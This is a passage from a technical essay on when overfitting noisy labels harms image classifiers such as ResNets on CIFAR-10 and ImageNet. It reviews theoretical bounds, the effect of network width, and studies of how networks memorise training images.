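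| Training labels | End of training | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Every label fitted | at most about n^(−c) |
| Share ρ flipped | Every label fitted | at least min{Φ(−2), (ρ/(c₃r)) × exp(−c₃r/ρ)} |
| Share ρ flipped | Stopped within one pass | at most about n^(−c′) |

Here c, c′ and c₃ are positive constants, and Φ(−t) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls more than t standard deviations below its mean. For example, Φ(−2) is about 2.3%.

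With flipped labels, the lower bound on the error does not depend on the number of training examples, n, so more data never brings the error to zero if the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the data. With clean labels or early stopping, the error goes to zero.

These are errors against the true labels. If the labels of the new examples are flipped at the same rate ρ, a classifier with true error L has a measured error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. With 5% of labels flipped, the error measured on a validation set would rise by only 90% as much as the true error.

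### Why fitting flipped labels turns the boundary

Consider the training examples that belong to class +1 but have the label −1. There are about ρn/2 of them. Their average position is μ plus the average of their noise, and averaging makes the noise smaller. The distance from μ to this average position is about

σ × √(p / (ρn/2)) = σ × √(2r/ρ).

A classifier that fits the flipped labels has all these examples on the negative side of its boundary, so their average position is on the negative side too. The boundary must then either pass between that average and μ, the centre of class +1, or leave μ on the wrong side. In both cases, μ is at most σ√(2r/ρ) inside the positive side. New examples scatter around μ with standard deviation σ, so at least a fraction Φ(−√(2r/ρ)) of them land on the wrong side. Wen and colleagues derive the same expression with an unspecified constant, then simplify it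 to the bound in the table.

With a fifth of the labels flipped and r = 2, the fitted boundary can be at most 4.5σ from the centre. If μ has length 40σ, the best boundary is 40σ from the centre, so the fitted boundary has to be turned at least 83 degrees away from the best one. A stronger signal does not raise the 4.5σ limit, so the fitted boundary has to turn further.

A higher ratio r helps. When the noise has more directions, the flipped examples are further from the centre of their class, and there is more room for a boundary between the two.

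With clean labels, the boundary does not have to turn. The ideal boundary leaves every training example at a distance of nearly ‖μ‖, so the maximum-margin boundary must have a margin at least that large. Input noise can contribute only about σ√r to that distance on average, so the rest must come from the signal.

Early stopping works because correct labels outvote flipped ones at first. During a single pass with a very small learning rate, every example pulls on the weights with nearly equal strength, and the weights stay close to

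w ≈ (η/2) × Σ (given label × x),

where η is the learning rate. Flipped examples cancel some of the signal, leaving (1 − 2ρ)μ on average. At ρ = 0.2 the signal is 60% as strong as with clean labels, but it points in the same direction. The flipped examples turn the boundary only later, as in the gradient-voting account of ResNets, although there the best epoch comes after many passes instead of one.

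### How much harm the theory predicts

The constant c₃ is unknown. If it is set to 1 for illustration, flipping a fifth of the labels with r = 2 gives a lower bound of about 5×10⁻⁶, or five mistakes in a million. Flipping a tenth with r = 20 gives 7×10⁻⁹⁰. The bound cannot exceed 2.3% for any choice of values.

The true error can be much higher than a lower bound. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, note that the maximum-margin classifier is often the same as the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. That solution's output equals the given label, +1 or −1, on every training example, which makes its error easy to work out when the signal is strong.

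The signal contributes an output of about 1 − 2ρ in favour of the true class. The noise has to supply the rest, which is 2ρ for a correctly labelled example and −2(1 − ρ) for a flipped one. The mean square of these corrections is 4ρ(1 − ρ). On a new example, the weights that produced them respond to unrelated noise and add a random amount with standard deviation 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)/(r − 1)). The error is the chance that this outweighs the signal:

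error ≈ Φ( −(1 − 2ρ)√(r − 1) / (2√(ρ(1 − ρ))) ).

| Flipped labels | r | Lower bound with c₃ = 1 | Estimated error | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 23% | |
| 40% | 32 | 2×10⁻³⁷ | 13% | highest ratio in Wen's simulation |
| 10% | 20 | 7×10⁻⁹⁰ | 3×10⁻⁹ | |
| 5.83% | 20 | 3×10⁻¹⁵² | 10⁻¹⁶ | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
| 20% | 223 | 5×10⁻⁴⁸⁸ | 3×10⁻²⁹ | ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 |

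The estimate is rough at r = 2, where the two classifiers need not coincide. It shows that overfitting in the linear model can be severe when noise is high and r is low. However, the model predicts no measurable harm for either ResNet, although both got worse in practice. At ImageNet's error rate, the estimate would reach one percentage point only if r were about 2.5, an eighth of the actual number of parameters per image.

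The theorem therefore distinguishes an error that vanishes as n grows from one that does not, but it does not predict the size of ImageNet's loss. At realistic sizes, even the ordering of the bounds can be misleading. If the vanishing error were exactly 1/n, it would be 8×10⁻⁷ for ImageNet, far larger than the lower bound of 3×10⁻¹⁵² on the error that does not vanish.

### Simulated data and wider ResNets

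Wen and colleagues checked the theorem on data drawn from the model itself. They varied n and p between 16 and 512, keeping p at least as large as n, so p/n ran from 1 to 32. The signal's length was 40 times the noise's standard deviation, and they flipped either none or 40% of the labels. They trained each classifier until its training loss fell below 0.05.

The final classifiers did well when trained on clean labels but overfitted when trained on flipped ones, although the best classifier reached during training did not overfit. Wen and colleagues report in the main text that overfitting occurred consistently with noisy labels, even though in theory it should be benign when p grows faster than n, but in the appendix they describe the high-ratio cases as benign. The estimate above fits the first description better, since it still gives an error of 13% at the highest ratio. The general pattern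 held when they varied the signal's length from 10 to 160.

When the signal was weak and p was large compared with n, the classifier did badly even on clean labels. In the linear model, each extra parameter comes with an extra input number that is mostly noise, so adding parameters can obscure the signal. A wider ResNet differs because it computes its extra features from the same image.

The more relevant experiment used WideResNet16-W, a 16-layer ResNet whose residual layers are W times as wide as in the thin CIFAR-10 design. Wen and colleagues flipped a fifth of CIFAR-10's labels and trained networks of seven widths, from W = 1 to W = 4, four times each. They used the same 200-epoch recipe as for ResNet-18. A layer-by-layer count gives these networks between 0.18 and 2.75 million parameters, or 3.5 to 55 per training image. That range includes ResNet-50's ratio on ImageNet.

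Validation accuracy at the end of training rose with width, most steeply among the narrowest networks. Accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed. This pattern fits the theorem, in which the lower bound for a fully trained classifier shrinks as r grows, while the bound for early stopping vanishes at any fixed ratio.

Extra width seems to have reduced the damage done by fitting wrong labels. The flat best-epoch curve supports this, because the best epochs should also have improved if wider networks had simply been better at recognising objects.

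The linear estimate correctly predicts that label noise does less harm in wider networks, but in real networks the harm shrinks much more slowly with width. At 20% noise, the estimate falls from 12% at W = 1 to about 0.4% at W = 2, which has 14 parameters per image, and to almost nothing at W = 4. Yet ResNet-18, which has four times as many parameters per image as the widest of these networks, still lost accuracy late in training when 20% of the labels were flipped.

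Wen and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. It overfitted strongly during 4,800 epochs. They had expected this because several next words are usually possible, so the one in the text is in effect a noisy label. But without a version of the task that has clean labels, we can't conclude from this run that noise caused the overfitting.

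### Does the ratio separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones?

The theory predicts harm only when some labels are wrong and the model has few parameters per example. Small ResNets on CIFAR-10 can have as few parameters per example as ResNet-50 has on ImageNet, but nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so the theorem predicts no peak in error for the narrow ResNet-18, and none appears. The missing peak is evidence only against the simpler idea that having few parameters per example does harm by itself.

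The result for ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the theory. The network has 223 parameters per image, the same as when it overfitted the original labels without harm. If that ratio is enough to make overfitting benign, flipping some labels should not have made the network deteriorate. If it is not enough, the labels alone can explain the original contrast between the datasets.

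Wen and colleagues describe the noisy CIFAR-10 runs as mildly overparameterised, and the formal definitions do not rule this out. Overparameterisation is "mild" when the number of parameters, p, grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n, and "heavy" when p grows faster than n. Both terms describe a sequence of ever larger problems, so neither applies to a single network trained on a single dataset, which has one value of p and one of n. A ratio of 223 parameters per example is as compatible with mild growth as a ratio of 2.

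On ImageNet, making the network deeper raises the number of parameters per example without changing the labels. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its accuracy fell at least as much between the 270-epoch and 900-epoch schedules. This isn't a clean test of the theorem, which describes classifiers that have fitted all their training labels, because the networks differ in depth rather than width and the larger one may also fit more of the wrong labels in the same number of epochs. It does show that doubling the number of parameters doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy at the training lengths people have tried.

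Wen and colleagues do not know at what ratio overfitting changes from harmful to benign, and they only conjecture that realistic training is closer to the mild case. They also leave open whether their proof extends to neural networks. They study a linear model because neural networks behave like linear models as their width goes to infinity. This supports using the number of parameters as p, but it applies best to extremely wide networks, which are the furthest from having too few parameters.

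### When the widest network is not the best

Making a network wider can also increase its test loss. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise per training example, test loss falls as width increases and then rises again. They call the rise at large widths the *final ascent*. When it follows an ordinary double descent, the loss falls, rises, falls and rises again.

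Their explanation divides the expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance from the clean data + variance from label noise.

Bias is the part of the pattern that the average trained model misses, and it shrinks as models get wider. Variance is the disagreement among models trained on different samples or from different starting points. The variance from the clean data rises and then falls with width, which produces double descent, while the variance from label noise keeps rising. If there is enough noise, this rise eventually outweighs the fall in bias and clean-data variance.

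Xue and colleagues derived this for a two-layer linear network with d inputs, p hidden units and a random, untrained first layer. With no penalty on the size of the weights, their formula for the noise part reduces to

variance from label noise = κ × min(p/d, 1), with κ = σ²d/n,

where σ² is now the variance of the noise in the labels. It stops growing once there are as many hidden units as inputs. With a penalty, it starts lower and approaches the same limit more gradually. For a penalty of 0.2 in their units, it is half its final value when p = d and 96% when p = 10d. Regularisation thus helps networks of intermediate width the most, which makes the final ascent more visible. It does not mean that regularisation makes wide networks worse than they would have been without it.

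The formula assumes that examples vastly outnumber both inputs and hidden units, so it does not describe a model that fits every label. Simulations with d = 100 covered some of the cases the formula leaves out. In them, the final ascent appeared when the number of examples was between half and four times the number of inputs.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, the outcome depended on the kind of noise, the amount of data and the weight decay.

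| Training data | Noise | Weight decay or method | Final ascent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of CIFAR-10, squared-error loss | 20%, random | 0.0005 | no, double descent |
| A fifth of CIFAR-10, squared-error loss | 20%, random | 0.001 | yes |
| All of CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 40%, random | 0.0005 | no |
| All of CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 30%, class-dependent | 0.0005 | yes |
| A twentieth of CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 60%, random | 0.001 | yes |
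| A fifth of CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 60%, random | 0.001 | no |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | a training method designed to resist noise | yes |

These results are consistent with the WideResNet experiment. Wen and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10, random flips and a weight decay of 0.0005, and under those conditions Xue and colleagues saw no final ascent even at twice the noise. But ImageNet's mistakes are not random. Human mistakes tend to change a label from one class to particular others, as class-dependent noise does. With that kind of noise, the ascent appeared with fewer wrong labels than with random noise, though the difference was not clear on CIFAR-100.

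Removing individual weights had a similar effect to reducing the width. Xue and colleagues removed randomly chosen weights before training. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, test loss was lowest when they kept every weight, but with 40% it was lowest when they kept only some. The same happened with 30% real labelling mistakes in a dataset of car photographs.

Wen's bound always favours a higher ratio, so the final ascent limits how far one can generalise from it. However, the evidence for the ascent is mostly about test loss, which can rise without more images being misclassified. It also compares networks of different widths at the end of training, not one network at different epochs. On ImageNet, deeper ResNets remained more accurate than ResNet-50 even after 900 epochs, so there is no sign that they had reached such an ascent. In an earlier version of the paper, Xue and colleagues wrote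 that precise criteria for when larger models are safe to use would be valuable, but they did not have any.

### What has to be large for overfitting to be benign?

Earlier proofs for the same kind of two-cloud data showed that overfitting is benign, even with flipped labels, when p is large enough compared with n. According to Wen and colleagues, most of them needed p to grow at least as fast as n², and one needed growth of only n log n. A large p helps because, in a very high-dimensional space, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other. A classifier can then fit a flipped label through that example's noise with little effect on its output for other examples.

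Hashimoto and colleagues extended these results to noise with occasional extreme values and to examples of very different lengths. They also found that a stronger signal makes the problem easier when the labels are clean, but does not always do so when some labels are flipped, because the classifier has to overcome the signal to fit the flipped labels.

Theorists have since proved similar results for neural networks with one hidden layer. In these networks the number of parameters no longer equals the number of inputs, and the conditions for near-perpendicular noise concern the inputs. This distinction matters when applying the results to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

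| | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, p | 11.2 million | 25.6 million |
| n log n | 0.54 million | 18 million |
| n² | 2.5 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Input values per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Inputs per training image, d/n | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If we ignore the unknown constants, both networks have more than n log n parameters but far fewer than n², so neither threshold separates them. If input dimension matters rather than parameter count, ImageNet has the higher ratio of input dimension to examples, but both ratios are well below 1, where the proofs do not apply.

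When there is less than one dimension per example, more dimensions per example can even be harmful. In Xue's formula, the harm from label noise is proportional to σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. If we use the share of wrong labels for σ² and the number of pixels for d, this quantity is about 20 times as high for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, which at least ranks the datasets correctly. But most of the difference comes from ImageNet's higher share of wrong labels, and the number of pixels is a poor measure of how many independent ways photographs can vary.

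*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the mild case. Its proof needs an input dimension only proportional to n, whereas previous proofs for such networks needed about n² log n. Overfitting is benign if the signal is strong enough, and the error is at least one in eight if the signal is very weak. This is compatible with Wen's lower bound, which at a fixed but high ratio is above zero but far too small to matter.

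Some networks never fit the flipped labels. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues proved that this depends on the strength of the signal. When the signal is weak, the network fits every label, including the flipped ones, and generalises badly. With a moderate signal it still fits every label but generalises well. With a strong signal it fits only the correct labels and also generalises well. Hinge loss is exactly zero once an example is on the right side of the decision boundary by a set margin. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the result does not carry over directly to the ImageNet runs.

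Counting directions is also too simple when some are much stronger than others. Hashimoto and colleagues replace the dimension with

(sum of the variances) / √(sum of the squared variances),

taken over all the directions of the noise. For p equally strong directions this is √p, so its square acts as an effective number of directions. If a million directions have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective number is only about 126. If the features inside a ResNet are as uneven as this, a network with hundreds of parameters per image could behave like the linear model at a ratio of 2 or 3. That would explain why ResNet-18 still deteriorates on noisy labels. It would also mean that the parameter counts of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reveal little about which one has more room to spare.

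### Tempered overfitting at any number of parameters

Mallinar and colleagues studied how overfitting changes as the amount of data grows and the task stays the same, which is closer to how people collect images. Most results showing benign overfitting require the dimension to grow with the number of examples. When the dimension is fixed, interpolating networks are usually tempered, meaning their error settles above the lowest possible error.

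They proved this for kernel regression, which predicts a number for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave much like it. The outcome depends on how quickly the strengths of the directions fall off. If the i-th strongest direction has strength i^(−α), with α above 1, and the method fits noisy targets exactly, then

squared error on new noisy targets → ασ² as n grows,

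where σ² is the variance of the noise. The unavoidable part is σ², so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ². If the strengths fall off faster than any such power, overfitting is catastrophic. It is benign if they fall off slightly more slowly, or if a fixed penalty on the weights stops the method from fitting the noise.

For the kernels that correspond to very wide networks with standard activations, α is (d + 1)/d when the data vary in d independent ways. Fitting the noise then adds σ²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance for d = 10. Overfitting is therefore not benign, even though such a network has infinitely many parameters per example.

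Real ResNets were more sensitive to noise than this. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with about 36.5 million parameters, or at least 730 per training image, on the two-class version of CIFAR-10. The plot of test error against the share of flipped labels approached a straight line with a slope of about one, as it did for ResNets trained to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. But with early stopping, the error on house numbers approached zero as the dataset grew, even with many flipped labels.

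A network that gave each new image the label of its most similar training image would produce a slope of one, since that label is wrong with probability ρ. At the label error rates that Northcutt's team measured, a slope of one would mean that networks that fit every label lose about half a point on CIFAR-10 and about six points on ImageNet. The measured declines on ImageNet were smaller, ranging from one point for ResNets to 5.4 for the Inception network. But some harm may be present before the best epoch, most of those networks had not fitted every label, and random flips in a two-class task are a crude model of ImageNet's label errors.

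In this account, label noise alone is enough to produce a contrast between the datasets, though the WideResNet experiment suggests that the number of parameters per image may also affect how much harm the noise does.

### When memorising noise helps

"Noise" has so far meant wrong labels or random variation that carries no information about the class. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied variation that differs between classes. All their labels are correct. Each example has two parts, one containing a feature shared by the whole class and the other containing noise of the form

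ξ = A_y ζ,

where ζ is random and the matrix A_y gives the noise a shape that depends on the class y. Photographs of cats, for instance, vary in different ways from photographs of trucks. A network that memorises an unusual cat may therefore learn something about other unusual cats.

Two quantities determine the result for class k. One is the strength of the shared feature relative to the noise. If it is high, the network classifies nearly all new examples of the class correctly. The other is the *noise correlation ratio*,

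Γ = (n_k × ‖A_kᵀA_k‖²) / (n_j × ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²),

where n_k and n_j are the numbers of training examples in class k and another class j, and ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. Γ is high when the noise within class k has more in common with itself than with the noise of class j. The error on atypical examples is then at most

Σ exp(−c L² Γ), summed over the other classes j,

where L measures how atypical the examples are and c is a constant. If the shared feature is weak and Γ is low, overfitting is harmful, and the error stays above a constant.

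Adding examples of other classes lowers Γ, so more data for common classes can make a network worse at recognising atypical members of a rare one. This should not matter much here, because CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size and ImageNet's largest class has less than twice as many training images as its smallest. Similarity between classes could matter more. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, which probably vary in much the same ways, and this would keep Γ close to 1. CIFAR-10 has a single class for all dogs.

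In a simulation with five classes and 100 training examples per class, Xu and Chen varied Γ and the strength of the shared feature. When Γ was high, test accuracy was nearly perfect even with almost no shared feature. The network was classifying new examples using patterns that earlier theory had treated as harmful noise.

They also tested a consequence of the theory on CIFAR-10. They scored each image by how much it adds to the measured variation of its class:

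score = ‖covariance of the class‖² − ‖covariance without the image‖².

The covariance describes how the images of a class vary together. High-scoring images tended to be unusual or hard to recognise, and removing them lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 more than removing the same share of low-scoring images. Fitting unusual images is therefore useful on CIFAR-10, where nearly all of them have correct labels. On a dataset with more label errors, the same score would probably also pick out some mislabelled images, since a photograph in the wrong class adds to that class's variation too.

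The proof requires both the width of the network and the number of input dimensions to exceed the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't meet the second condition, since they have about 16 and 9 times as many training examples as input dimensions. Like Wen's theorem, the model shows that an effect is possible without predicting its size in a ResNet. But it means that a fair test has to separate two kinds of ImageNet photograph that a network can fit late in training, mislabelled ones that pull the decision boundary out of place and rare views that help the network classify similar photographs.

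## Rare images, many classes, and memorisation that helps

Memorising an image's label helps a network if the label is correct and similar images turn up later. By one measure, ResNets memorise about a third of ImageNet's training images, and ResNets trained without those images do worse on new ones. This makes it harder to explain why fitting even more of ImageNet does harm. A plausible explanation is that networks fit the useful images before the harmful ones, but the evidence is indirect.

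### Scoring how much a network memorises

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of a training image x with label y as

mem(x) = P(predicts y after training with x) − P(predicts y after training without x).

The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A score near 1 means the network gets the image right only if it has trained on it. A score near 0 usually means the network learns the right answer from other images, but it can also mean the network gets the image wrong even after training on it.

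Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs to score 50,000 images with a standard error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. Each network was therefore trained with some images and without the rest, so the same networks could be used to score every image. They trained 2,000 ResNet-50s on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100.

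An unusual photograph of a bobsled, for example, would be in the training data of about 1,400 of the 2,000 ImageNet networks. If 1,330 of those 1,400 classify it as a bobsled, but only 210 of the other 600 do, its estimated memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.02.

Because each network trains on only 70% of the images, the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be for the full dataset. The method can also miss memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) points out that two very similar images that look unlike the rest of their class will not score highly, because the network can learn the label of one from the other. When one is left out, the other is still in the subset about 70% of the time, so neither would score much above 0.3 even if the network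 memorised both.

### What memorised images are worth

About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or 410,000, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points when Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50 without these images, and by about 2.6 points when they left out the same number at random. They think the random images mattered less because most of them were easy, so the network could learn the same things from the remaining images.

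Some of the memorised images have wrong labels. If training labels are as noisy as validation labels, the 5.83% estimate of label errors implies that at most 18% of the memorised images are mislabelled, and the higher ReaL estimate implies at most about half. Leaving out the mislabelled images probably raised accuracy, so the correctly labelled ones may contribute more than 3.4 points. But a network trained without an image also misses any general features it could have learned from it, so the 3.4 points measure the benefit of training on these images, not only of memorising their labels.

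Feldman and Zhang also measured the influence of each training image x on each test image x′:

infl(x, x′) = P(correct on x′ after training with x) − P(correct on x′ after training without x).

They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. For comparison, they ran the same search on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

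| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them appear in these pairs. Training ResNet-50 without the paired training images lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, averaged over 100 runs. On the 888 influenced test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Each memorised image therefore seems to help the model classify one or two similar test images and to have little effect on the others.

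Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

Feldman and Zhang did not publish the same removal test for ImageNet's pairs. If accuracy on the 1,462 influenced images fell by the same 27 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points. Beyer and colleagues measured a similar loss of about one point between 270 and 900 epochs, so the benefit from these pairs and the harm from long training may be similar in size. The pairs leave out weaker influences, which could add up to more, and negative influences, such as a mislabelled image that causes the network to misclassify a similar test image.

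Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and trained 4,000 new final layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features had been learned from every image, so leaving an image out when training the final layer made little difference. Most memorisation therefore happens before the final layer. If late training on ImageNet does harm through memorisation, it probably changes the features as well as the final layer.

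### Why a learner that wants the useful images also fits the useless ones

Feldman proposed that memorising is necessary when a dataset has a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of image that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A class such as "bird" includes many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. In a training set of n images, some of these kinds will appear only once. A learner that has seen one image of a kind can't tell whether its frequency is about 1/n, in which case it will probably turn up again in a large test set, or far lower, in which case it probably won't.

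Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 training images. Half of all images come from 500 uncommon kinds and the other half from 500,000 extremely rare kinds. Nothing about one kind reveals the label of another.

| | Uncommon kinds | Extremely rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Kinds that appear exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
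| Chance that a new image is of one of those kinds | 18.4% | 0.05% |

If the learner memorises none of the 684 images that are the only ones of their kind, it has to guess on new images of those kinds and gets half of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 9.2 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 184 uncommon kinds. The learner can't distinguish the images of these kinds from the 500 useless ones, so it has to fit all 684 to guarantee that it fits the useful ones.

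Feldman's theorem gives the general cost of not fitting these images:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of images seen once that the learner gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also worked out a case with 50,000 training images and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training images are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on those kinds is wrong 90% of the time, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). If no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, refusing to memorise barely reduces accuracy, even if many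 images are the only ones of their kind.

That example has as many images and classes as CIFAR-10, but even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%. ResNets do much better on CIFAR-10, with errors of 6% or 7% in Kaiming He's experiments. CIFAR-10 may have a shorter tail than the example, or its rare images may have more in common with the rest of their class than the theory allows.

Fitting a label that may be wrong can also be the best choice. If 10% of the labels in the two-class example are wrong, memorising the only image of its kind gives the right answer for that kind 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benefit of memorising all 684 images falls from 9.2 points to 7.4, but is still large. Feldman's extension to noisy labels similarly multiplies the added error from not fitting an image by how much more likely its given label is to be right than any other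 label.

This argument does not apply to a mislabelled image of a common kind. A network can learn the correct label from the many similar images, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and may be harmful. Feldman argues that most wrong labels in benchmark datasets are on unusual images, which would make such cases rare. But ImageNet's labelling process often confused similar classes, so it may have more wrong labels on ordinary images than he assumes.

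*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, uses influence to draw the same distinction between useful and useless rare images. Both kinds have high memorisation scores, but only the useful ones help the network classify at least one test image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

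### Why 1,000 classes should need more memorising than 10

ImageNet has about a quarter as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so more of its images should be the only one of their kind. If a class contains kinds with frequencies pᵢ and has m training images, the expected share of such images is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ⁻¹.

The number of classes also matters. Suppose a network can narrow down the label of an unusual image it hasn't trained on to k similar classes, and then has to guess. If the network fits the image when it does train on it, the image's memorisation score is 1 − 1/k. An unusual dog in CIFAR-10 might be mistaken for a cat, but in ImageNet it could be mistaken for any of several similar breeds.

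The table combines the two effects for Zipf frequencies. The number of kinds and the values of k are only illustrations.

| | Images per class | Kinds per class | Share that are the only one of their kind | k | Contribution to average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 19% | 2 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, equally varied classes | 1,280 | 5,000 | 33% | 10 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, less varied classes | 1,280 | 1,000 | 18% | 10 | 0.16 |

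If ImageNet's classes are as varied as CIFAR-10's, having fewer images per class raises the share of images that are the only one of their kind from 19% on CIFAR-10 to 33% on ImageNet. But an ImageNet class such as a single dog breed is probably less varied than CIFAR-10's class of all dogs. If ImageNet has a fifth as many kinds of image per class, the share is about the same for both datasets, and ImageNet needs more memorising only because it has more classes that are similar enough to confuse.

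Feldman and Zhang did not compute memorisation scores for CIFAR-10, but the average score is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy. When Papyan and colleagues' ResNets had just fitted nearly all their training labels, that gap was about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet. The average scores were therefore about 0.11 and 0.34, so the average ImageNet image needed about three times as much memorising. The networks trained without augmentation, and the ImageNet ones used less than half of the dataset, which probably raised both figures.

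In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave each CIFAR-10 image a *consistency score*. This is the chance that a network classifies the image correctly without having trained on it, averaged over training sets containing 10% to 90% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks at each size. If a network fits all its training labels, an image's memorisation score is one minus the chance of classifying it correctly without training on it, so images with high consistency are memorised little. Most CIFAR-10 images had fairly high consistency scores.

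Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that narrow classes contain more uniform images. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 overall, but networks trained on small training sets classified its most typical images correctly more often than those of CIFAR-10. Even networks trained on 90% of the data usually misclassified some images in both datasets. Many of these images looked mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. More training data worsened predictions for the ambiguous images because it strengthened the pattern that their labels contradicted.

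*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of class count directly by training ResNet-18 on the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Memorisation scores for images in the first 10 classes rose with the number of classes, even though the number of images per class stayed the same. The trend was very similar on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet.

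In another experiment, Kozal and colleagues trained on between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-10. They found that smaller training sets led to more memorising, but judged the number of classes to be the stronger influence. Both results point towards more memorising on ImageNet, which has more classes and fewer images in each.

They suggest that a network with limited capacity has to learn more general features when it has more classes, and that these features fit unusual images less well. Another explanation is that each new class adds a possible wrong answer for images the network has not trained on, which raises the score even if capacity is not a problem. Their results for wider networks give the capacity explanation little support. If limited capacity forced ResNet-18 to memorise, widening it should have lowered its average score on CIFAR-100, but the average soon levelled off and the highest scores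 rose.

### Deeper ResNets memorise less on average, but not every image

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023), Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for ResNets with 8 to 110 layers, using 400 random subsets for each network. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, accuracy on training images rose faster than accuracy on images left out of training. Beyond it, training accuracy was already close to 100%, while accuracy on left-out images kept improving, so the difference shrank.

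On ImageNet, they used MobileNets, small convolutional networks designed for phones. The average score kept rising with network size, because even the largest network had not fitted all its training images. Enlarging a network should therefore reduce average memorisation if the network can already fit its dataset, and increase it if it can't. This may be part of the reason ResNet-152 did not hold up better than ResNet-50 when Beyer and colleagues trained both on ImageNet for 900 epochs.

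As networks grew, some images' scores rose and others fell, which the averages don't show. Larger networks had more images with scores close to 0 and more with scores close to 1, on CIFAR-10 and the other datasets. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with ResNet depth, ignoring changes smaller than 0.05.

| Change in score as depth increases | Share of CIFAR-100 training images |
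|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% |
| Hardly changes | 24.3% |
| Rises | 17.5% |
| Falls | 14.5% |
| Other | 12.1% |

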